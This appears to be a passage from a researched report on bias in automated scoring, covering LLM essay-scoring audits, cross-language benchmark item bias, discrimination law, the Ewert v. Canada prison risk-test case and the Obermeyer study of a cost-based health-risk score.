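Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the TOEFL English test, looked at race in the same collection of essays. According to The Hechinger Report, which saw their unpublished draft from June 2024, GPT-4o scored 13,121 essays without any information about the students. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 against 4.3).

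GPT-4o's extra deduction for Asian American students, which the researchers estimated at a quarter of a point, may have nothing to do with race. GPT-4o gave the top mark to three essays, while human raters gave it to 732. Asian American students had the highest average human score, 0.6 points above the overall average, so a scorer that marks strong essays down would lower their scores the most. If GPT-4o's deduction grew by about 0.4 points with each extra point of human score, that would account for the whole quarter point. Even so, marking strong essays down would be a neutral practice that disadvantages one racial group more than others, which is the starting point for a disparate-impact claim.

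Other scoring programs have erred in the opposite direction. An older ETS system tended to overrate TOEFL essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some had memorized well-organized paragraphs that were off topic.

The prompt may also matter. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each mark and told it how common each mark was, which the ETS researchers had not done. On about 5,200 school essays, the model's average score for each demographic group was close to the human average. It still awarded no 6s and gave too many 3s and 4s. Giving nearly all essays middle scores leaves little room for differences in how groups are treated, so the small gaps between the model's averages and the human ones are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem.

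Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, show that a finding of bias can depend on the measure used. They compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with PEG, an older scoring program, on 541 essays by third and fourth graders, many of them still learning English. For the total score, the language models' errors were not significantly larger for English learners. But at equal human scores, being an English learner explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation, a small but significant effect. PEG's errors were larger for English learners overall, but it showed no significant difference at equal human scores.

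### Twelve thousand TOEFL essays

The largest recent test, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), compares non-native writers with one another. It used 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The scorer was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra training on 480 other essays with human scores. ETS has published only a broad band for each essay (low, medium or high), and the model's scores matched the band for 78% of essays.

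Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was about a third of a point for medium-band and high-band essays and a fifth of a point for low-band essays. German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band, while Japanese and Korean speakers scored 0.34 below it. By Gayed's published counts, the model placed 79% of the European group's high-band essays in that band, compared with 56% of the East Asian group's.

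The mix of writers' native languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of these essays (56 and 52), but the model underrated one group and overrated the other.

Gayed leaves open whether the gap is a bias. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and European writers may cluster nearer the top of it. A rough calculation from the published counts shows how much this could matter. It assumes that each group's human scores follow a bell curve, and estimates the gap that a perfectly fair scorer would show:

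| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Fair scorer, if human scores contain no errors | Fair scorer, if reliability is 0.8 | Fair scorer, if reliability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The width of the bands alone explains little of the gap, but combined with ordinary rater error it could explain anywhere from half to nearly all of it, depending on how reliable the raters were. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers the most, which Gayed takes as a sign that the effect is not peculiar to Gemma. But that study used essays from the same collection, with the same broad bands, so it would show the same pattern whether the gap came from the models or from imprecise human scores. The exact human scores, or a second rating of some of the essays, would show which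 explanation is right.

An audit confined to the usual categories could easily have missed the gap. All the writers were non-native, so an audit could not have compared them with native writers. An audit by race would have pooled Japanese and Korean speakers with Hindi speakers, whom the model scored 0.29 standard deviations above average. Across the five Asian languages from Hindi to Japanese, the average shortfall is 0.14, about half the figure for the three East Asian languages.

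### When the human raters share the bias

These tests all use human scores as the standard. Suppose the raters in the first example had taken 0.3 points off every non-native essay because the phrasing annoyed them. A model that copied them perfectly would show no gap at equal human scores and would pass the audit. A model that scored the essays on their merits would appear to favour non-native writers by 0.3 points, and an auditor might wrongly adjust it to remove the difference. A model trained on the raters' scores is likely to reproduce the penalty, because it is trained to match those scores even when they are wrong.

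The Rasch model can detect that one rater is harsher than the others on a group's essays, but if all the raters are equally harsh on that group, it will underestimate the quality of the group's essays.

Burleigh and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored Black students 0.71 standard deviations lower than Asian and Pacific Islander students. Human raters had scored the groups in the same order, even though they had been trained to avoid bias. The raters may have been unfair, or American schools may have taught one group better than the other. The agreement between the model and the raters is consistent with both explanations.

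A more varied panel of raters would help. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses a collection in which 80 trained raters with many different first languages each scored the same 140 essays by Asian learners of English. The raters judged how well the English worked for communication among non-native speakers, rather than how close it came to a native speaker's. An auditor could check whether a model's scores agree more closely with these raters' scores than with a conventional panel's, although 140 essays are too few to detect small gaps.

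Auditors can also alter the essays, much as the name-swap tests altered résumés. Debelak and Ziegler inserted 50 typos into each essay and scored the essays again with a small language model. The share rated "high" fell by about 22 percentage points, though the arguments were the same. An auditor could insert mistakes typical of Korean or German speakers into essays by native speakers and measure the penalty for each. The auditor would still have to judge whether the penalties suit the purpose of the exam. Grammar is part of what an English test measures, but a history teacher testing whether a student understands the causes of a war has less reason to count it.

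### Translated test questions

Auditors often check whether a model serves speakers of different languages equally well by translating an existing test and comparing the results. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, checked whether translated questions stay equally hard. About 100 language models answered the 250 school mathematics problems in MGSM in 11 languages, and the multiple-choice questions in Global MMLU, which cover many subjects, in seven.

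A model may do worse in Swahili on every question, but that would not by itself be differential item functioning (DIF). To account for such overall gaps, the researchers put each language on the same scale as English, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then looked for other questions that were still harder or easier than in English. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions they tested had significant DIF, from 34% in one language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. For Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, with a high of 69% in Swahili. For flagged questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points.

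A bad translation is one possible cause. Another is that the models' training data covered a topic often in one language and rarely in another, in which case the question is fine and the models' knowledge is uneven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent. But a difference of a few points between a model's English and Swahili totals is hard to interpret when so many individual questions behave differently. Dhar and colleagues recommend checking each question and retranslating or dropping the ones that shift.

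### What discrimination law would make of the gaps

American civil rights statutes list national origin but not first language, and the two overlap only partly. The EEOC's 1980 guidelines treat discrimination based on a national-origin group's linguistic characteristics as national-origin discrimination. Courts have been more cautious. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a federal appeals court ruled that an employer could fire a bilingual worker for speaking Spanish on the job, since he could have spoken English. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), another appeals court accepted that accent and national origin are closely linked, but let the city reject a Filipino applicant because his accent would have made it harder for him to do a job dealing with the public.

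Japanese writers could plausibly claim national-origin discrimination, since nearly everyone whose first language is Japanese is of Japanese origin. A claim about the gap between Hindi and Telugu speakers would be weaker in America, because most of them share a national origin. It might do better in Britain, where the legal definition of race includes ethnic as well as national origins.

To count as legal discrimination, a lower mark must also have a consequence for the student. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in federally funded programmes, which include most schools and universities. It would probably cover a mark that decides a course grade or a university place, but probably not a mark on a practice essay that a teacher runs through a chatbot. An accusation of cheating is a clearer harm, and *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment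 equity* reports that detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native speakers. In employment, the Supreme Court held in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) that a worker challenging a transfer must show some harm to the terms of the job, but the harm need not be significant.

Proof would be the hardest part of a legal claim. In American education, private claimants generally have to show intent, and a gap in model scores between groups with equal human scores does not show that the model, let alone a school, marked anyone down because of national origin. An applicant who failed an employer's essay test could claim disparate impact, but that claim starts with pass rates, which are weak evidence about the scoring model. Human raters put 43% of the European group's TOEFL essays in the high band and 22% of the East Asian group's, a ratio of 0.50, so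 a test that required a high-band score would fail the four-fifths rule even if humans did all the scoring. The employer would reply that the job requires good written English. The comparison at equal human scores would become useful only at that point, as evidence that the model also measures something else.

British claimants would not need to explain the gap, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that people alleging indirect discrimination need not show why a test disadvantages their group. The case concerned a civil-service promotion test that ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, for reasons nobody could identify. An employer can still try to justify such a test.

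Gayed suggests that if the gap proves to be a bias, the testers could measure it and correct the scores. In an American hiring test, however, Title VII bans adjusting scores by group, so an employer could not add a third of a point for Korean applicants and would have to retrain or replace the model.

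## Ewert v. Canada and prison risk tests for Indigenous prisoners

Courts seldom rule on measurement non-invariance, but the Supreme Court of Canada came close in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The Correctional Service of Canada (CSC), which runs the federal prisons, had for years scored Indigenous prisoners with psychological tests that nobody had shown to work for them. Jeffrey Ewert challenged the tests and won without proving that any score was wrong. He is Métis, one of Canada's three recognised Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. By 2018 he had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons.

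### Five tests and what depended on them

None of the five tests uses machine learning, but each turns a prisoner into a score or rating that officials rely on.

| Test | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) | Whether someone has a psychopathic personality; also used to predict reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) | The probability, from 0% to 100%, of a new violent or sexual offence within a set time after release |
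| Static-99 | The long-term risk of sexual and violent reoffending among men convicted of a sexual offence, based on facts that cannot change |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender (VRS-SO) | The risk of sexual reoffending, including how far treatment has changed it |

The PCL-R matters most because its score is also the most heavily weighted input to the VRAG and SORAG. An assessor rates the prisoner 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. Most items fall into two equally weighted groups. Factor 1 covers personality, such as glibness and superficial charm, and Factor 2 covers way of life and past behaviour, such as juvenile delinquency.

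The Federal Court's trial judgment, *Ewert v. Canada* (2015), reports that a psychologist placed Ewert in the 100th percentile on Factor 1 and the 51st on Factor 2 in 1995. A second assessment in 1999 placed him in the 98th and 61st. The averages, 75.5 and 79.5, put him above the cutoff for psychopathy, but his Factor 2 scores alone were close to those of a typical inmate.

CSC officials considered the scores when they set Ewert's security level, reported on his suitability for parole and decided whether he could leave prison briefly under escort. They used the scores to refuse him an escorted absence at least three times. Because of his PCL-R score, staff also did not believe his denial when another patient in a treatment programme falsely accused him of inappropriate behaviour. Ewert waived every parole hearing, and Justice Michael Phelan, the trial judge, accepted that he did so partly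 because his scores were likely to lead to a refusal.

### Fifteen years of complaints

Ewert filed his first grievance in April 2000. He argued that the tests had been developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research showed they were valid for anyone else. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* describes how CSC responded. CSC first replied that a psychologist saw no reason why one of the tests would be invalid for Indigenous men. It later told Ewert that it had sought advice from a psychologists' board in Alberta, but it never obtained that advice. In 2005 it said a review was under way, and that answer helped it win in the Federal Court in 2007 and on appeal in 2008. No evidence has emerged that CSC finished the review.

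In an internal email, a CSC employee predicted that Ewert would win and argued that using such measures "artificially inflates need and risk ratings" for Indigenous prisoners. The 2007 judge treated this as one employee's opinion. He also rejected the claim of racial discrimination, reasoning that CSC treated prisoners differently largely because of their past conduct. The appeal judges agreed that the right comparison was with non-Indigenous prisoners who had the same past conduct.

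That comparison assumes that two people with the same record are equally dangerous whatever their background, which is much of what Ewert disputed and what a validity study would have to test. It also fits the PCL-R badly, because half of the test's score depends on an assessor's view of someone's personality.

### The expert evidence in 2015

The 2007 and 2008 rulings decided only one part of the lawsuit that Ewert had begun in about 2005. The other part, on hold until then, reached trial in 2015. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that tests like these are open to four kinds of cross-cultural bias, which he called conceptual, structural, metric and predictive variance. He described three ways to look for it:

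1. Confirmatory factor analysis checks whether the items group together in the same way in each population.
2. Item response theory checks whether the items measure the same thing in the same way, which is a search for differential item functioning.
3. Regression checks whether a given score goes with the same rate of reoffending in each population.

The regression resembles the one for essay scores, with reoffending as the outcome:

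log[P(reoffend) / P(not reoffend)] = a + b·S + c·I + d·(S × I)

S is the test score, and I is 1 for an Indigenous prisoner and 0 for anyone else. If c and d are both zero, the score means the same for everyone. If d is negative, the score is worse at separating high-risk from low-risk people among Indigenous prisoners.

According to Hart, nobody had completed any of these analyses for the five tests. Given the cultural differences, he thought the tests more likely than not worked differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was small and tolerable or profound. He would not have applied the scores as they stood to Indigenous prisoners, and preferred a structured clinical assessment that treats the scores as one piece of information about the person.

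CSC's expert, Marnie Rice, saw no basis for cultural bias. Phelan gave her evidence little weight, partly because she had not disclosed that she co-wrote the VRAG and SORAG manuals. For those two tests, she relied on numbers from an unpublished master's thesis with very few Indigenous subjects, though she did not stand by its analysis.

The best evidence on the PCL-R was a 2013 study led by the psychologist Mark Olver, which suggested that the checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous prisoners. Nearly all of its predictive power came from Factor 2, which predicted less well for Indigenous prisoners than for others. Factor 1 had no predictive value. Rice testified that the two factors had to be used together. Phelan saw no reason to have confidence in a combination of an unreliable element and a less reliable one, and he adopted the description of Factor 1 as "junk".

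This part of the judge's reasoning is weaker than it looks. He had questioned how much weight the study deserved, and Hart had discounted it for its small sample. The judgment also does not report how well Factor 1 predicts reoffending among non-Indigenous prisoners. If Factor 1 does not predict reoffending in either group, the PCL-R is a poor test of risk, but that failure is not evidence of cultural bias. Factor 2's lower accuracy for Indigenous prisoners is better evidence of bias.

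It was also difficult to say whether a finding about Indigenous prisoners in general applied to Ewert, because a white family in suburban British Columbia had adopted him at about six months old. Hart testified that people belong to a culture by identifying with it, and that they can adopt another culture to varying degrees. Phelan noted the point but did not decide the case on that basis.

He ruled that CSC had broken the *Corrections and Conditional Release Act*, which requires it to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure its information about prisoners is accurate. He also found that CSC had breached section 7 of the constitution's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects liberty and security of the person. He did not decide the claim under section 15, the equality guarantee, because the facts were not developed enough. The two sides had called only four witnesses in total, and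 none had measured the tests' effect on Indigenous prisoners as a group.

Phelan barred CSC from using the test results on Ewert. He planned to extend the ban to all Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed that the tests were reliable for them.

### Missing evidence and the burden of proof

In 2016 the Federal Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. Justice Eleanor Dawson held that Ewert had to show that the tests produced, or were likely to produce, false results for Indigenous prisoners. He had shown only that nobody knew whether they did. Hart had conceded that the bias might be small, and Dawson considered it a legal error to treat an absence of evidence as proof.

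She was right statistically, because an unvalidated test may still be accurate. But Matychuk points out that the ruling required Ewert to produce evidence that only his opponent could provide. A prisoner cannot collect the scores and later convictions of thousands of other prisoners. Under this approach, an institution is safer in court if it never studies its tests.

### What the Supreme Court decided

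Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges restored the finding that CSC had broken the statute. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for them, changed what Ewert had to prove. Ewert needed to show only that CSC had not taken all reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information, not that it had relied on any. In practice, a prisoner may have to show some reason to doubt the information.

CSC argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, and that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at prediction. Wagner answered that the statute covers "any information about an offender", and that a high risk of violence is information about someone in the ordinary sense. He added that even if CSC's distinction was sound, the duty could mean relying on scores that predict strongly rather than poorly. The government had defended the tests as more objective than a clinician's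 judgment, and Wagner saw this as another reason to require evidence that they worked.

The Court then found a breach based on CSC's conduct. CSC had known of the concerns since 2000, and its former head of research accepted that a study was feasible. It had already stopped using another risk scale on Indigenous prisoners because of possible bias, and researchers in other countries had checked some of the five tests on minorities. CSC had done nothing comparable and went on using the scores without qualification. Wagner also relied on the statutory principle that prison practices must respect cultural differences, which he read as directing CSC to pursue real equality in results. To keep using the tests, CSC at least had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the findings, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them.

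Justice Malcolm Rowe, joined by Justice Suzanne Côté, would have dismissed the appeal. He read the duty as covering facts, such as a prisoner's age or criminal record. If Ewert scored in the 98th percentile and a clerk wrote 89th, CSC would have to fix it, but Ewert would have to challenge the test's validity through a grievance and then judicial review. Rowe pointed out that the next subsection, which lets prisoners ask for corrections, uses "information" to mean facts of this sort, and he thought Parliament was unlikely to have given the word a different meaning in each subsection.

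Rowe also asked how valid a test must be to count as accurate, and whether CSC would have to study Métis prisoners separately from other Indigenous prisoners, women separately from men, and people from reserves separately from everyone else. Auditors who split job applicants by race and sex have the same problem, because each split leaves smaller groups to study. Wagner did not say how fine the divisions must be, but his reasonable steps standard partly answers the question. It requires more of an institution that has had a credible warning about a particular group, as CSC had for 18 years.

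All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. Under section 7, he argued that using the tests was arbitrary, so he had to show that it had no rational connection to predicting reoffending. A test can be noticeably less accurate for one group and still have some connection. Under section 15, he claimed that the tests led to harsher treatment and longer imprisonment for Indigenous people. Wagner accepted that the tests might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but the evidence did not show that they overestimated those prisoners' risk or led to harsher conditions.

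| Claim | What Ewert had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of accuracy | CSC had reason to doubt the tests and did not take reasonable steps to check them | Breach (7–2) |
| Section 7, liberty and security | Using the tests had no rational connection to predicting reoffending | Rejected (9–0) |
| Section 15, equality | The tests overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk and led to harsher treatment | Rejected (9–0) |

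### Why accuracy reached further than equality

A test can be less accurate for a group without making the group as a whole look more dangerous. Suppose a test labels 100 of 200 prisoners in each group high-risk, and records show who went on to reoffend:

| | Non-Indigenous | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk, and reoffended | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Labelled low-risk, and reoffended | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
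| All prisoners who reoffended | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

The test labels half of each group high-risk, so an audit of selection rates would find no disparity, as with the uneven hiring tool. The groups also reoffend equally often, but the labels predict reoffending much less accurately for Indigenous prisoners. An Indigenous man labelled high-risk has a 45% chance of reoffending, though officials familiar with the general figures would assume 60%. Indigenous men labelled low-risk are more likely to reoffend than those officials would assume, an error that Wagner said could undermine public safety. In the regression, d is about −1.4.

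If a test's errors cancelled out across the group, an equality claim like Ewert's would fail even with perfect data. The duty of accuracy would still apply, because it covers each prisoner's information and does not depend on a difference between groups.

Wagner cited official reports that Indigenous prisoners are more likely than others to receive high security classifications, spend time in segregation and serve more of their sentence before first release. An audit confined to legal categories would have found these disparities, but it could not have shown how much the tests contributed to them. The equality claim required that measurement, which nobody had made.

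Laws outside Canada also impose accuracy duties, though they were mostly written with facts in mind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile credit and background reports to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". People could disagree about whether such laws also cover predictions, much as Wagner and Rowe did about the Canadian law. American federal prisoners have less legal protection, because the Bureau of Prisons has exempted its central inmate files from the Privacy Act's accuracy rule.

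Ewert's remedy was also narrow. The Supreme Court declared that CSC had broken its duty, but it did not restore the injunction or invalidate any decision about him. He would have to challenge each decision separately.

### The class action over the Custody Rating Scale

Ewert's lawyer, Jason Gratl, has since raised the equality claim again over a different test, the Custody Rating Scale. CSC has used the scale since 1991 to help decide whether new prisoners go to minimum, medium or maximum security. In 2021 two Indigenous women, Martha Kahnapace and Aileen Michel, sued on behalf of prisoners they said the scale had placed at too high a security level.

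The Federal Court of Appeal's *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025) describes the scale's two parts. One assesses how a prisoner will adjust to the institution, using five items such as escape history and drug use. The other assesses security risk, using seven items such as prior convictions and sentence length. Both include "street stability", which covers work, education, family life and housing. The plaintiffs argue that colonisation damaged these parts of Indigenous people's lives, so the scale gives Indigenous prisoners higher risk scores because of a history of oppression. Canadian judges must consider that history when they sentence Indigenous offenders. Since 2019 CSC has also had to consider it, but when assessing risk, CSC may do so only if that history could lower the level of risk.

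Researchers have disputed the scale's validity for women since at least 2004, when Cheryl Webster and Anthony Doob published an article calling it classification "without validity or equity" and CSC researchers published a rebuttal. The evidence in the Federal Court case *Kahnapace v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023) included both articles, a later CSC study revalidating the scale for Indigenous and non-Indigenous women, and two versions of a systematic review of risk assessment with Indigenous peoples. Hart gave expert evidence for the women and Olver for the government. Justice Aylen did not decide who was right about the scale. She refused to let the case proceed as a class action because a warden sets each security level after weighing many pieces of information, so the scale's influence would have to be examined prisoner by prisoner.

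In March 2025 the Court of Appeal made it possible again for the equality claim to proceed. It agreed that the claim was badly drafted, with little more than bare assertions of discrimination. But Justice Mary Gleason held that a court could decide for all Indigenous women together whether the scale discriminates against them as a group. She relied on earlier rulings that discrimination need not affect every member of a group. For example, an employer that denies benefits to pregnant workers discriminates against women, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. The fact that CSC had sometimes placed Michel at a lower level than the scale indicated therefore did not defeat the claim.

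Gleason's account of the equality test also suggests that the women have an easier task than Ewert had. Under a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, claimants must show that a state practice contributed to a disproportionate impact, but not that it was the main cause. Courts may infer the link, and they should remember that statistics may not exist. The government does not dispute that Indigenous women as a group receive higher security classifications than other women. The women must still show that the scale contributes to this gap and reinforces the group's disadvantage.

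In *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*, Schofield (2025) reports that Gratl put the class at about 1,000 women and said the main aim was to make CSC revise its classification system. The ruling gave Michel one chance to redraft the claim and one to reapply for certification, using the evidence already filed. No later decision on certification appears to have been reported by late 2026, and no court has ruled on whether the scale overstates Indigenous women's risk.

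## The health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Ewert wanted CSC to find out whether its tests predicted reoffending as well for Indigenous prisoners as for others. That kind of check assumes the recorded outcome is a good measure of what matters. A health-risk score that American hospitals used would have passed such a check, because a given score meant about the same future medical costs for Black and White patients. But hospitals used the score to find the patients who most needed help, and at any given score the Black patients were sicker. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) reported this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The score is the best-known example of label bias, in which the recorded outcome a model learns from differs from what its users care about, and differs more for one group than for another.

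### What hospitals used the score for

Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses, in which nurses coordinate treatment and patients get extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

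Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it sent their doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

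The software used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its maker had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the theory that the most expensive patients would need the most help.

Cost is a sensible first choice for measuring illness because sick people generally use more care, insurers record every payment, and no single number measures health. The Society of Actuaries judged ten of the most widely used risk-scoring tools by how well they predicted cost, and nonprofit hospitals and government agencies have built similar tools.

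However, spending depends on getting care as well as on needing it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients at the hospital cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why, but they mention transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes to Black patients as possible reasons. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

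### Equal costs, unequal illness

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the score is well calibrated for cost. The third row shows its calibration for illness. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

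A little algebra shows why an accurate cost model could hardly have avoided this. Suppose, as a simplification, that a patient's cost is C = k·H, where H is the amount of illness and k is what the health system spends per unit of illness. If k is lower for Black patients and the score is calibrated for cost, then at any score

(average H of Black patients) / (average H of White patients) = k(White) / k(Black)

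If the health system spends 20% less per unit of illness on Black patients, they will be 25% sicker than White patients with the same score. More accurate cost predictions would not close this gap.

The count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because it relies on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor get fewer of them. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is wider than 26%. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, which do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis but are available only for patients who were tested. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

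### The same score checked against two labels

A hypothetical score rates 100 patients "high risk" in each of two groups of 1,000. The hospital later learns which patients had large bills and which were seriously ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 100 | 100 |
| High-risk patients with large bills | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| High-risk patients who were seriously ill | 60 (60%) | 70 (70%) |
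| Other patients | 900 | 900 |
| Other patients with large bills | 45 (5%) | 45 (5%) |
| Other patients who were seriously ill | 90 (10%) | 180 (20%) |

An auditor who uses the bills as the label will find nothing wrong with the score. It is calibrated, selects both groups at the same rate, and misses 47% of the expensive patients in each (45 of 95). With illness as the label, the same score fails calibration in both score bands and misses 60% of seriously ill patients in group A (90 of 150) and 72% in group B (180 of 250).

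### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many Black patients a score without the gap would have selected. They simulated replacing a White patient just above the 97th-percentile cutoff with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. These swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

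Those two percentages are the study's most quoted result, but the second comes from a simulation that used how sick patients turned out to be, which no model knows in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers used the hospital's own data to train three new models that differed only in the label they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs among the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
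|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The realistic increase is therefore from about 14% to 27%, still nearly double. The models differ much less in accuracy, so a developer comparing them on that alone would have had little reason to expect them to select such different patients.

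The right share depends on who benefits from the programme, which the study did not measure. It relied on the same assumption as health systems, that the neediest patients benefit most.

Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but they did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

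After the researchers contacted the software's maker, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients did. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They did not change the training process or the inputs, which excluded race.

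### Audits that trust the label

New York City's formula for hiring tools would have given a perverse result here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's patient records and 17.7% of those with scores above the 97th percentile, so Black patients had a higher selection rate than White patients. The impact ratio for White patients was about 0.63, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have reported a disparity against White patients.

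The formula also ranks the retrained models backwards. If the test patients had the same racial mix as the whole sample, the ratio for White patients would be about 0.83 under the total-cost model, 0.51 under the avoidable-cost model and 0.37 under the chronic-conditions model. Only the total-cost model would pass, even though it finds the fewest chronic conditions.

A name-swap test would not have helped, because the software received neither names nor race. The score would also have passed a calibration check for each race if the auditor had compared it with costs. To find the gap, the auditor needed race data and a second outcome closer to the programme's purpose than cost.

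Recent audit tools can have the same weakness. *KAISEN* (2026) describes software that audits clinical risk models by reporting selection rates, error rates and calibration for each subgroup. The paper notes that the cost score's aggregate metrics did not reveal its bias. This understates the problem, because calibration against cost did not reveal the bias even when the researchers split the patients by race.

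Missing diagnoses can hide a model's errors in the same way. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (2025) examined models that screen for transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, and found a low risk of harm from algorithmic bias. It also reports that Black Americans bear a disproportionate share of missed and late diagnoses of the disease. A fairness check that treats recorded diagnoses as the truth counts an undiagnosed patient as healthy, so when a model overlooks that patient, the check scores the model as correct.

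Some researchers have tried to detect a bad label before deployment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) uses a statistic based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the statistic differed sharply between Black and White patients when predicted cost defined "high risk", but not detectably when predicted chronic conditions did. Even with the chronic-conditions label, differences remained among lower-risk patients. Published audits of the labels in clinical models that hospitals already use seem to be rare.

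Hospitals do not always check even a model's accuracy before they adopt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. The model turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. An ordinary accuracy test was enough to reveal this failure, but the cost score would have passed such a test.

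Bias can also enter through a model's inputs. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that a language model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. Ambulance use differed by race among about equally ill patients, so the model could rate White patients as more urgent. The name-swap tests of pain treatment could not have detected this bias.

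The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing labels than New York's rule does. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which discusses how to document data bias under the Act, treats some measurement bias as inevitable, but as especially serious when it skews labels against a vulnerable group. A provider that wrote "we use cost to represent need" would at least give regulators an assumption they could challenge.

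### New York's letter and the federal rule on decision tools

On October 25, 2019, New York State's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum makes the software, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

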